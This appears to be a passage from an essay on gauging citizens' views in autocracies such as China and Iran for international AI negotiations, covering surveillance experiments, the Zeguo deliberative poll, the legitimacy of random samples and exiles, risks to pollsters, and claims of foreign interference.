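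Promising people confidentiality may not make them much more willing to answer sensitive questions. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) describes an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Some were reminded that the government could monitor them, and others were assured that encryption protected their answers. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about 3 points, and by about 6 among people who followed foreign media. The assurance had no detectable effect.

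### Sincere opinions formed under censorship

A list experiment cannot show whether someone sincerely holds an opinion because censors have kept the alternatives from her. She may support face recognition because she has read about the thieves it caught but not about the people it wrongly identified. Support for a ruler can also depend on what people believe about each other. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) examine whether authoritarian leaders become more popular when people think they are already popular.

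It would be wrong to ignore such opinions, because everyone's views depend on what they have heard. A pollster who discounted Chinese answers for this reason would be deciding for Chinese people what they really think, much as their government does. It is better to test whether their opinions change when they have more information. Yuyu Chen and David Yang did this with nearly 1,800 students in Beijing, in a study published in 2019. Free access to the uncensored internet had little effect by itself, because most students did not use it to read political news. Students whom the researchers also encouraged to visit foreign news sites kept reading them, and this had a lasting effect on their political views. This suggests that a single survey may record opinions that would change after a few months of open debate.

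### Deliberation in Zeguo

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people receive balanced information, discuss a question with each other and with experts, and then answer a confidential questionnaire. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes one held in the Chinese township of Zeguo in 2005. Local officials were considering thirty building projects that would cost about 137 million yuan in total, but they expected to raise only 40 million. They promised to fund the projects that participants rated highest.

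The organisers drew 275 names from the household register, and 257 people came for a day of discussion. Teachers from local schools led groups of about sixteen and were instructed not to reveal their own opinions. Afterwards the participants gave higher ratings to sewage treatment and a main road that crossed many villages, and lower ratings to a town square that its supporters had promoted as good for the town's image. According to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*, 84 of the 92 deputies in the local congress approved the twelve projects chosen.

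About two thirds of the sample were men, because households could choose whom to send, and the register probably missed many of the town's 120,000 migrants. Still, the officials kept their promise, and ordinary farmers decided how to spend public money. *Public Consultation through Deliberation* describes this as the first deliberative poll that a government both ran and implemented as policy.

But the officials had also chosen the thirty projects. Negotiators might learn a good deal from a similar poll about how Chinese people want AI to work in schools or clinics. The ruling party is much less likely to permit a poll on whether the police should use AI to find its critics, let alone promise to follow the result.

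### Whether a sample can authorise anything

Nobody in China or Iran has agreed that 1,000 participants in an online dialogue may decide anything for them, and nobody can remove those participants if they decide badly. This weakens the argument that a random sample has a mandate because everyone had an equal chance of being in it. Athenian officials chosen by lot had such a mandate, but Athenian citizens had accepted the lottery as part of their constitution.

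Baogang He's *Reconciling deliberation and representation* (2015) discusses several theorists, including Cristina Lafont, who question the legitimacy of deliberative polls. Lafont objects that the participants' opinions are no longer those of the public, because everyone else missed the discussion. Letting the sample decide would mean asking everyone else to defer to strangers. In Zeguo, the authority to spend the money came from the officials and the deputies, and the sample had only the influence they gave it.

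A sample can still provide evidence. If a global dialogue of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about 170 would live in China. Even if the organisers picked them at random, the margin of error would be 7 or 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to settle the wording of a clause, but if 80 per cent of them wanted a right to challenge AI decisions, a Chinese delegate would struggle to call the right a foreign value. Under the four senses of speaking for a people, such a result can help show whether a government tracks its people's interests, but it does not authorise anyone to speak for them.

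### Exiles and civil society

Some people claim to speak for a population without a survey or an election. The political theorist Michael Saward argues in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that representation begins when someone claims to stand for others, and that the claim's legitimacy depends on whether those others accept it. An election is one way to find out whether they do. Saward also distinguishes the people a claim is about from the audience that hears it, and for exiles these are often different groups. Diplomats in Geneva can applaud an Iranian exile's speech, but people in Iran cannot safely say whether she speaks for them.

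Some exiles have better evidence than others that they speak for their country's citizens. Svetlana Tsikhanouskaya ran for president of Belarus in 2020 and left the country after the election. Many voters sent photographs of their ballots to an independent project that challenged the official result. But she had campaigned on freeing political prisoners and holding new elections, so the vote gave her little mandate on AI. In 2023 several hundred thousand people signed an online petition naming Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, as their representative, but nobody could tell how many of them lived in Iran.

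Campaign groups inside a country may know more about current conditions than exiles do, but they face more pressure, and governments can set up friendly groups. An exile or campaigner does not need a mandate to report facts, however. If a Uyghur engineer explains how a police database flagged her relatives, whether her account is true does not depend on whom she represents. Negotiators can also take her arguments seriously without assuming she speaks for all Uyghurs.

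### Risks to pollsters and participants

Conducting opinion surveys under authoritarian governments can be dangerous. According to American Affairs, the Chinese authorities jailed the survey researcher Yang Guansan after the 1989 protests, when his report on public discontent was found on the desk of Zhao Ziyang, the party leader they had just removed. Iranian authorities arrested Abbas Abdi and two other pollsters in 2002 over a survey in which most respondents favoured talks with the United States.

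Participants take risks too. The dissidents who monitored the Helsinki accords knew the risks, but someone who answers questions online for a small payment may not. China Leadership Monitor points out that Chinese respondents never know whether the government can see their answers. A person's age, town and religion may be enough to identify her, especially alongside a long answer in her own words. Researchers can collect less of this information, but that makes it harder to check whether their sample resembles the population. They should not ask a question if they cannot protect the people who answer it, so some of the most important opinions will remain unknown.

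### Whether going around a government is interference

Authoritarian governments can object to the whole approach.

1. A state has a right to manage its affairs without foreign interference.
2. Foreigners who collect its citizens' political opinions and use them in international talks interfere in those affairs.
3. So they violate the state's right.

The second premise is too broad. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters a state is free to decide, and a voluntary questionnaire involves no coercion. China's state media also poll foreigners. Global Times' *56% of respondents say China-US cooperation can benefit world peace, development* (2024) reports on a survey in 20 countries, including the United States, India and Germany.

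A government has a stronger complaint if others treat a poll as a substitute for its consent. The poll's organisers, who often have foreign funding, choose the questions and are not accountable to anyone in the country. A rival power could also publish only the answers that embarrass the government. Organisers can address much of this complaint by asking the same questions in democracies, publishing all the results, and letting every government comment on the questions in advance but not veto them.

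Surveys of citizens may need permission from some governments. Under Chinese rules from 2004, for example, foreign organisations must use licensed local agencies for surveys and get official approval for surveys on social questions. Pollsters who follow these rules still depend on the government, and breaking the rules exposes local staff to punishment.
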